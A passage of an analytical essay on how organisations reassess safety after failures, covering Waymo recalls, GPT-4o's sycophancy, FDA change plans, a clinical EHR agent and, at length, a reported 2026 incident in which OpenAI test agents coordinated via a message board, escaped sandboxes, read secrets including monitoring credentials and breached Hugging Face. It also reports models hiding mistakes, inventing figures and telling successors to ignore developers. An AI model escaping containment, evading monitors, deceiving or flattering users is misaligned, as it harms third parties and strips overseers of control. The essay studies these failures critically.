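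Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November, before it filed. The other recall, for closed freeway lanes, still had no remedy at the end of the month, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until there is one.

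Before it lifts the restriction, the California DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for a decision. Waymo must therefore stay off the state's freeways until it produces that evidence, whereas the shuttle and the 737 MAX kept flying until somebody produced evidence against them. The rules changed along with the product. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter readiness criteria for permits and broader data reporting, which should make it easier to see whether a fix keeps working.

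A second Waymo repair is in doubt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, and that the whole affected fleet had received new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that software had failed. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

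### How a good average can hide a specific hazard

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis ends before the autumn incidents, but including them would have made no difference because nobody was hurt.

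A company's average injury rate can stay low even if its cars repeatedly injure people in construction zones, as rough arithmetic for Waymo shows. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had one injury crash per million miles. Over the whole distance, they would have had 270 and Waymo about 49. The spring and autumn recalls describe 24 entries or incidents in all. If every one of them had injured somebody, Waymo's total would have risen to 73, still 73 per cent below the human figure.

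The average shows whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries overall, but the DMV had to decide whether the cars were safe around closed freeway lanes, which make up a tiny part of the miles driven. That depends on how often a car enters a closure when it encounters one, and 270 million miles of mostly ordinary driving provide very little evidence about that. The people at risk are also different, since a road worker behind a line of cones gets little benefit from fewer collisions at city junctions.

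Shared software makes this kind of hazard worse because the cars' errors aren't independent. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars made the mistake on the same day. One unusual road layout could therefore send several cars towards the same crew at freeway speed.

None of this disproves the 82 per cent figure, which is a good reason to leave the cars on city streets, as California did. The freeway ban may even cause some injuries if passengers who lose their ride drive themselves instead. That risk is a reason to restrict only the dangerous activity and to lift the restriction once the evidence supports doing so, but it is a weak reason to accept a known fault that the company can avoid by staying off freeways.

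### OpenAI's flattering update

No regulator was involved when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published an account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The second account added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

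The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By 27 April, after two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI contained the problem before it could fully explain it.

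Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for some time. The automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

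People often enjoy being agreed with, so a flattering model and a better model would both have done well in the A/B test. Its result was therefore no evidence against flattery. OpenAI also had no launch evaluation that measured sycophancy, so the testers' impression, though imprecise, was the only evidence about the problem.

The same preference had probably affected the training. Developers refine a model by rewarding it for good answers, and this update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An organisation that approves changes one at a time can miss failures caused by their combined effect, as Boeing did with MCAS.

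OpenAI then said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, offer users an optional early-testing phase, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would announce even updates it expected to be subtle, which it had not done with this one. In Argyris's terms, this was double-loop learning, because the new rules changed what counts as evidence.

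OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. This change made part of the old assessment out of date, because flattery that is merely irritating in a coding assistant can be dangerous to someone in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI wrote both accounts and judges for itself whether it keeps the promises in them. A tester who feels uneasy still has to persuade the company's managers, but under the new rules managers can no longer dismiss the concern just because no metric supports it.

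### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A company can restore an earlier version of a chatbot in a day, but the maker of a medical device often can't change its product so freely. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is a problem for makers who want to retrain their AI software whenever hospitals buy new scanners, because a slow review can leave patients with the worse version.

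In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

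A hypothetical program detects collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the new version finds at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs on old and new scanners alike. Monitoring shows that the program finds only 88 per cent on one new scanner model. The retrained version finds 96 per cent on that scanner but only 93 per cent on the old ones. The maker can't release it under the plan, although it would help hospitals with the new scanner. The FDA and the maker set the limit before there was a product to release, so neither can lower it to suit the result.

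If monitoring instead showed that doctors were using the program on children and that it missed many of the children's cases, the plan would not help, because extending the program to children would change its intended use and require a new review. Such plans can cover only changes the manufacturer has foreseen, so they speed up the repair of expected problems. For unexpected problems, the manufacturer still depends on the kind of post-sale review that ISO 14971 requires, and sometimes on a recall.

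Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined those recalls in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025). They matched the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6 per cent, had been recalled, 182 times in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

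Such early recalls suggest that ordinary use quickly revealed faults that the original review had missed. Lee and colleagues connect this with a lack of clinical validation, since most AI devices reach the market by a route that does not require tests on patients. That explanation is plausible, but the study can show only an association. Many of the devices were also too new to have been recalled in their third or fifth year, which raises the 43 per cent share of early recalls. A recall doesn't always mean that the AI was at fault, because a scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a faulty cable.

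Recall counts are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because a manufacturer that looks hard for faults will recall more devices than one that ignores complaints. The 890 devices without a recall include some that work well and, very likely, some with errors nobody has noticed.

### A clinical agent corrected by its users

Many faults are too small for a recall but still matter to a doctor who relies on a patient's record. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company handles such faults. Hyperscribe, an agent made by Canvas Medical, turns a consultation into entries in the patient's electronic health record. It transcribes the audio, picks out what the record needs, fills in the details and prepares commands such as a diagnosis or a prescription. It can use only command types that the record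 system already permits, and it can log each stage so that engineers can trace where an error began.

Clinicians can comment on the agent's work during or after a consultation. One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the agent recorded them as hers. Engineers traced the mistake to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a transcription service that was better at recognising speakers. Clinicians made only two more comments of this kind afterwards.

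Before releasing a new version, the company runs it on 823 test cases, most of them from real consultations. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring guides. Two of them worked independently on each case, choosing the best and worst of several notes and listing what a good note should contain. The company accepted a guide only if a language model using it scored the best note above the worst in repeated trials. The clinicians' work took 919 hours, but the guides are reusable, and testing another version costs about $3,600 in computing.

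The median score rose from 84 to about 95 per cent over seven versions. The first four versions, which included new prompts and guardrails, all scored between 83 and 84 per cent. The fifth scored 94.7 per cent after Canvas Medical adopted newer underlying models. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more than the company's own changes to prompts and data formats. If one supplier's update can raise the score by 11 points, another could lower it, and the tests give the company a way to detect a drop before doctors notice it.

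The live comments also improved. Between September and December 2025, error reports fell from 79 to 30 per cent of feedback, and positive remarks rose from 14 to 45 per cent. There were only 107 comments over the whole period, and the monthly percentages could come from as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. The users were early adopters, and there was no comparison group. Canvas Medical funded the study and employed or contracted several of its authors, including the one who did the analysis. The study shows that a company can run such a cycle, but it is much weaker evidence that the cycle caused the improvement.

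Tests and comments revealed different faults. Clinicians complained that they could not stop a paused recording without resuming it first, and the company redesigned the controls. The scoring guides would not have exposed this problem because they covered only finished notes. Comments don't allow a fair comparison of two versions, and a busy doctor may not notice a wrong entry.

As with Waymo, averages should be read with caution here. In the first version, the median score was 84 per cent, but a quarter of notes scored below about 54. The newer models raised that lower quartile to about 81 per cent. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary, fell only from 33 to about 28 points, so some notes must still have scored very badly.

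The most serious fault that Shah and colleagues report gets the least attention in their paper. It appears in a table of how the company classifies complaints, where the example of a problem needing longer research is "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)". If one patient's information entered another's record, a doctor could prescribe the wrong drug. As with the invented agent that opened the wrong customer's records, one confirmed case is enough to reopen the assessment. The paper doesn't report what caused the contamination or whether anyone paused the agent during the investigation. An improving median doesn't resolve such a case, and a company that sorts every complaint into the same queue needs a separate rule for the few that should stop the system.

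### Who could force a reassessment

California could take Waymo off its freeways because the company needs a permit to operate. The DMV did not have to prove that anyone had been injured or find the fault in the software. Federal regulators had a broader reach but had used a slower tool, the recall, which requires a manufacturer to repair a defect. They received the recall report in June, after Waymo had decided on the remedy, and the cars were back on freeways eight days later. A permit is more useful when an earlier repair has already failed, because the regulator can withhold permission until the new repair has worked.

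The FDA has similar power over device makers, since it can refuse a change or decline to approve a plan in advance. But it depends heavily on manufacturers and hospitals to report faults, and manufacturers begin most recalls themselves. Hospitals can stop using a device sooner than the FDA can act, but each sees only its own patients. If a fault produces one strange result a year in each of 200 hospitals, it will look like bad luck to each of them, and only the manufacturer or the FDA can add up the cases.

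ChatGPT's users had no formal power, but they got the update reversed because the flattery was obvious, millions of people met it at once, and OpenAI had an earlier model ready. Public complaint is a poor way to correct faults that users can't see, and a worse way to correct faults they like. If the update had been a little less flattering, its ratings might have stayed good for months.

The clinicians using Hyperscribe had a better channel for feedback, because Canvas Medical linked their comments to investigations and tested each change. But the company decided which complaints to act on and when a version was ready. A medical practice could gain more control by writing triggers into the purchase contract that it could enforce without understanding the model. For example, the contract could require that any mixing of patients' data suspends the agent at that practice until the supplier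 explains the cause.

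## Why did early warnings at OpenAI not reopen the assessment?

Users and regulators could see what ChatGPT and Waymo's cars were doing and object to it. When a company tests a model internally, usually only its own staff can do that. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their intended environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, so that the results would show the models' full ability. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with those safeguards on, played a smaller part.

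OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither contains a risk assessment for the test environment, but they describe how it was set up. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many agents had no permission to use the internet or contact other agents, though they could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI was therefore relying on at least two assumptions, that an agent without permission couldn't reach the internet and that agents with separate tasks couldn't communicate. People at OpenAI saw evidence against both in late May, more than six weeks before the breach.

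### Four chances before the breach

The first warning came from training runs, which used the same infrastructure as the tests. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI writes that around that time an internal team observed both an agent using the shared service as a message board and instances of disallowed internet access. The company doesn't say which team it was, whom the team told or whether anyone opened a case.

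Training continued after the missed chance in May. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against*, Willison (2026) uses a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" experimental model to 11 June, when agents could still use the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that set up a new message board in July had been through training while the first one existed. The missed chance therefore left the fault open for longer and also gave the next model an opportunity to learn from it.

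A second chance came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but the responders apparently didn't discover this until the following week.

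The third chance began late on 4 July, when heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken administrator control, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. The repair was quick. Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

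OpenAI had a fourth chance to reopen the assessment when it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Unlike leaving a test running, restarting one requires someone to act, and the company already knew that agents had taken over a shared service. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart, agents reached the internet again. This disproved the assumption that the repair had restored the isolation, just as the first closed-lane incident in October disproved Waymo's. Waymo knew about its incident, but no alert led OpenAI to act for another eleven days.

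The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from early on 11 July until 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

### The alert on 19 July

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible until a week after the event.

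The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool detected unusual activity in accounts connected with the shared service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. According to OpenAI's timeline, by 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine underneath their environment, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

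A shutdown within two hours would have come before all three events. The alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, which may explain part of the delay. OpenAI says it investigated the alert before stopping the evaluations, and that may explain more of the delay than the early hour does. When the possible loss is large and still growing, containment should come before investigation, even if the alert later proves false.

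The monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a problem in its own network but did not show that another company had been harmed. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

### A security fault or a behaviour problem

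On 5 July OpenAI treated the takeover of the shared service as a security fault, and its responders found and closed the weakness that had let someone in. That works well against an outside intruder, who then has to find another weakness. But these intruders were agents in OpenAI's own tests, and two days later the company ran such agents again on the same kind of task.

If OpenAI had also treated the event as a behaviour problem, it would have had to ask why agents with a set task were taking over shared systems, and whether they would try again. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody yet understood the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. According to the technical report, agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In Argyris's terms, OpenAI completed the first loop within hours, when responders restored the isolation,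 but didn't begin the second, which would have meant asking whether that kind of isolation could hold these agents.

There was already reason to doubt that the environment was safe. The agents had taken control through a weakness that the software's maker didn't know about, and blocking it made the environment safe only if they couldn't find another. OpenAI was relying on that while running ExploitGym to measure how good the agents were at finding weaknesses. A high score would therefore also have been evidence that the sandbox was unsafe.

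OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. That may well be true of the original design. But by 7 July, the company had newer evidence than its tests. It could have waited until it had removed the shared service from the environment, or until there was an independent second barrier behind the service.

The repair also made the problem harder to see, because rebuilding the service unintentionally cleared the message board. This removed the most visible sign of the behaviour but left its causes in place. Responders had preserved the old service's storage, and reviewing it could have turned up weeks of messages between agents and signs of internet access going back to May. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions such a review before the restart.

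### What the leaders didn't know

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much it mattered when the company made the July repairs. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had described it on 27 June, a week before the outage. It is more surprising that the leaders did not know about the June description, because the on-call responders worked in the same area as they did.

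Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy fits this case well, because nobody had to hide anything for the pattern to be missed. One group saw odd behaviour in a training run, another handled a network alert, and a third repaired a broken service. Each event had a tolerable explanation on its own, but together they showed agents repeatedly getting around the same barrier over six weeks. OpenAI had no common record in which somebody was bound to notice the pattern.

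Senior executives had heard a more general warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

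Despite the headline, the executives' response in that exchange was closer to refusing than to ignoring the warning. They understood the concern but gave the schedule priority, so better communication would not have been enough. The Times saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous and the article gives no exact dates. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. He doesn't dispute the exchange in that summary.

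The employees were right about the gap. Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task. These monitors covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says they did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach. The company had removed safeguards from these tests to measure the models' full ability, and had not added the monitoring that could have partly made up for their absence.

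### Who could stop or restart the tests

On 27 June the on-call staff "advised" that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised, who made the decision or what would have changed it. It also doesn't say who approved the restart on 7 July. It plans to set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

People could stop the tests in practice, as they did on 19 July. 杨 also reports that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. The company had senior people with authority, but it seems to have had no rule that a failure of isolation must be brought to them and that they must then decide what to do.

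The pause rule from the database company shows how such a trigger could have worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-day halt would have cost OpenAI $500,000 and a breach of another company would cause $50 million in damage. A halt would have been justified if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing the breach. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real and that agents were moving through the network, so 1 per cent would not have been a demanding standard. But a responder who counted OpenAI's losses and not Hugging Face's could sincerely conclude that the halt wasn't worth it.

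The employees' reasoning on 27 June is unknown. One plausible explanation is that they expected agents in a hacking test to produce alerts that look like hacking, so they considered the matter settled once the alert was traced to ExploitGym. The trace showed where the activity came from, but not whether the test allowed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. That is a serious omission, because a company that doesn't know why its staff let a test continue can't tell whether they lacked information, authority or time. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their investigation doesn't cover the 27 June decision.

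### What people could have known at the time

OpenAI writes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account published the same day it writes that they "should have". Jackson and Ford (2026) are more critical in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, writing that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity, starting in late May.

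Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) singles out the late May sighting and the June alert, but staff saw both among other alerts. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its staff investigated in those weeks, or how many were harmless. If there were hundreds, the decision on 27 June is easier to excuse. Many training runs were also allowed some internet access, so the May sighting could have looked like a faulty setting.

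OpenAI can't make the same excuse for 5 July, when responders had confirmed that someone had taken administrator control. They could see that the environment no longer worked as designed without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also didn't need hindsight to know that the chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests, since this was a fact about its own systems and two employees had complained about monitoring. It could just as easily have asked beforehand who had to approve a restart.

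Other facts were available, but somebody had to search for them in the preserved storage or in the agents' reasoning, where the agents often stated plainly what they were doing. During the intrusion, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

The causes of the behaviour were much harder to see in advance. OpenAI later counted 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. ExploitGym's builders had suggested that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have known that agents would get stuck. Foreseeing that stuck agents would pool their efforts across separate tests would have been much harder. The investigation also found that the prototype's predecessors or early versions had increasingly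 probed their surroundings during one training run, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Staff could have discovered this earlier only by reviewing the training records for that kind of behaviour.

Nobody could reasonably have listed the particular software flaws that the agents would find. But an organisation that can't list the ways out of isolation has little basis for saying that it has closed them all, which is an argument for reopening the assessment after the first failure of isolation.

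### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring. In both accounts, it says the current system "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running at the time. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about unauthorised access, and a monitor that reads their reasoning has far more information than a tool that watches network traffic.

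The evidence for it is retrospective, however. OpenAI says that for its review of past runs, it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall (the share of bad behaviour it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It doesn't say whether the system behind the "more than a day" claim includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI improved the monitor using this incident and then tested it on the same incident. The result would then show that the monitor can recognise this incident, but would be much weaker evidence that it would have done so in July or would recognise a different one.

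A test on a known incident also doesn't measure false alarms, and OpenAI gives no figure for them. They are a particular problem in ExploitGym, where agents are meant to attack software and a sensitive monitor might flag permitted work. If a company made 10,000 test runs a week and the monitor wrongly paged staff for 1 per cent of them, staff would get a false page about every 100 minutes and would soon develop alarm fatigue.

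The promised warning time of more than a day is also vague. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, and the first confirmed disclosure of secrets from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 on 11 July. If that disclosure marks the breach, the page could have come anywhere from almost immediately to 52 hours after the agents regained access. Even a late page would have been useful if somebody had then stopped the tests.

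OpenAI's response to earlier warnings gives reason to doubt that somebody would have reassessed whether the environment could contain the agents. The sighting in late May came more than six weeks before the breach, the June alert two weeks before, and the security incident on 5 July more than five days before. Each gave OpenAI more time than the one-day minimum promised for the monitor, but none led to a reassessment. OpenAI now expects responders to severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June only if "false" meant that the activity hadn't happened. If staff could also dismiss an alert because they had traced it to a known test, they could have made the same decision.

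Hindsight is less likely to have skewed one test by OpenAI. Its coding product has an automatic reviewer that checks certain actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI tested the reviewer on a set of the agents' runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company doesn't mention adapting the reviewer to the incident first. But it calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs or the false alarm rate.

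The training runs in May and June could provide a better test. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its largest training runs by then, but hasn't said whether they covered the runs in which the message board began. If the monitors did cover those runs, either they missed weeks of unapproved communication or people didn't act on what they found, and either would count against the claim. If not, OpenAI could run the pre-July version of the monitor on the records of those runs and on a sample of ordinary tests, then publish how soon it would have paged someone and how often it would have raised a false alarm.

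## What did the later reassessment change, and what else did it find?

On 20 July OpenAI learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. After the takeover of the shared service, it had restarted its tests within two days, but this time it did not. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company halted all work on its research computers in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the halted work item by item to decide what could safely resume. It also quarantined the research prototype that had done most of the damage.

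On 7 August, OpenAI separately determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that the company paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, while researchers looked for evidence in smaller runs that the models behaved as intended.

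It isn't clear how much of this the breach caused. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had already promised in the Preparedness Framework to pause development if a model became Critical. If Astra's abilities were the deciding reason for the pause, a similar breach by a weaker model might not have stopped any training.

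### Which runs OpenAI monitors

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include the evaluations behind the breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so nobody was monitoring it. The monitoring plan therefore depended on the risk assessment it was supposed to check, and OpenAI had no monitor to reveal mistakes in that assessment.

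The August rule, which is based on a model's capabilities and access to tools, requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of every other use with tools. By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal uses involving tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as running the models being monitored, though the figure varies widely between types of work. This cost gives managers a lasting reason to ask for exceptions to monitoring, so it matters who may grant them and whether anyone records them.

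### Stopping by default

The most important change is the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, because it makes pausing the default when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams about any likely violation of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

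Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June they would have needed a reason to stop it. NASA and the FAA had the older default and let flights continue while engineers looked for an answer. The new default also means that responders don't have to estimate probabilities at night. Requiring near-certainty that an alert is false will cause many needless pauses, but these are worthwhile if a breach would be a hundred times as harmful as a halt. The rule's weak point is the grading of alerts, because an event that the software ranks as moderate never starts the 30-minute clock.

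OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors first detecting something. With the 30 minutes for responders, a pause could come an hour after the first detection. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to pause, counting only from the alert.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a faster way to carry out the decision and covers safeguards from training to public release. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the same figure. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models also stop.

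Thirty-five seconds is about 1 per cent of that hour, so a faster switch makes little difference unless people also decide faster. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access. If a research model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, without waiting for a person to decide. An internal team saw a model reach the internet in late May, but nothing was stopped. Stopping a model's output, even automatically, doesn't stop a command that is already running on somebody else's server.

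### Permission to continue

In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of model misbehaviour.

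The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complex behaviour. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules. Requiring fresh documents before a run can continue works somewhat like an expiry date, which the shuttle's O-ring waivers lacked, but only if somebody can refuse to accept the documents.

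The November account describes two further safety reviews, one before employees can use a research model and another before public release. OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. These reviews would not have helped in the summer, because the message board, the June alert and the July takeover all occurred in the research stage, which the prototype was never going to leave. The September guidelines are more relevant to the failure because they apply during training.

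### Searching the old records

A look-back review starts from the suspicion that similar events went unnoticed before the first detection. If a monitor catches each event with probability q, independently of the others, an average of 1/q events occur up to and including the first one it catches. When q is 10 per cent, an average of nine events go unnoticed before the first detection. The detected event also shows investigators what to look for, so they can search old records for signs that nobody had thought to check.

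A look-back is meant to find as many similar events as possible, so OpenAI was right to tune the monitor with hindsight. The search will still miss events whose logs are gone and events the monitor can't recognise, such as those where the agent's reasoning gave no sign of what it was doing.

The number of cases found is easy to misread because it can rise when the problem shrinks. Suppose the invented database company's agent takes ten unauthorised actions a month, and the monitor catches two. The company then removes half the causes and installs a monitor that catches 80 per cent. The agent now takes five unauthorised actions a month and the monitor catches four, twice as many as before.

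A look-back exaggerates the effect. If the company runs the new monitor over the previous six months, it should catch 48 of the 60 actions. The old monitor had already caught 12, so if those are among the 48, the company's total rises by 36 in a single day. Sorting the cases by when they happened, instead of when they were found, removes the jump. But it also makes recent months look better than they were, because some of their cases are still undiscovered.

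### What OpenAI disclosed

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six more cases that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September, not all of them escapes. Models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to the public internet without asking. One model invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. Another, from the Astra family, wrote summaries of its own work that included directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Better isolation would do little about invented figures or hidden mistakes, which is a reason to search for other kinds of problems as well as repeats of the last incident.

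The earliest of these cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before the public heard of it. Others had also begun to find cases before OpenAI announced them. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that evidence had emerged of another group of OpenAI's agents taking over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed the takeover.

Counts of the cases differ. Reuters put the number at about two dozen in mid-September. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), counted 19 that OpenAI had published by 16 October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked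 websites* (2026). His press release said "at least 80". He also claims that the company had disclosed only 28 of these cases, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

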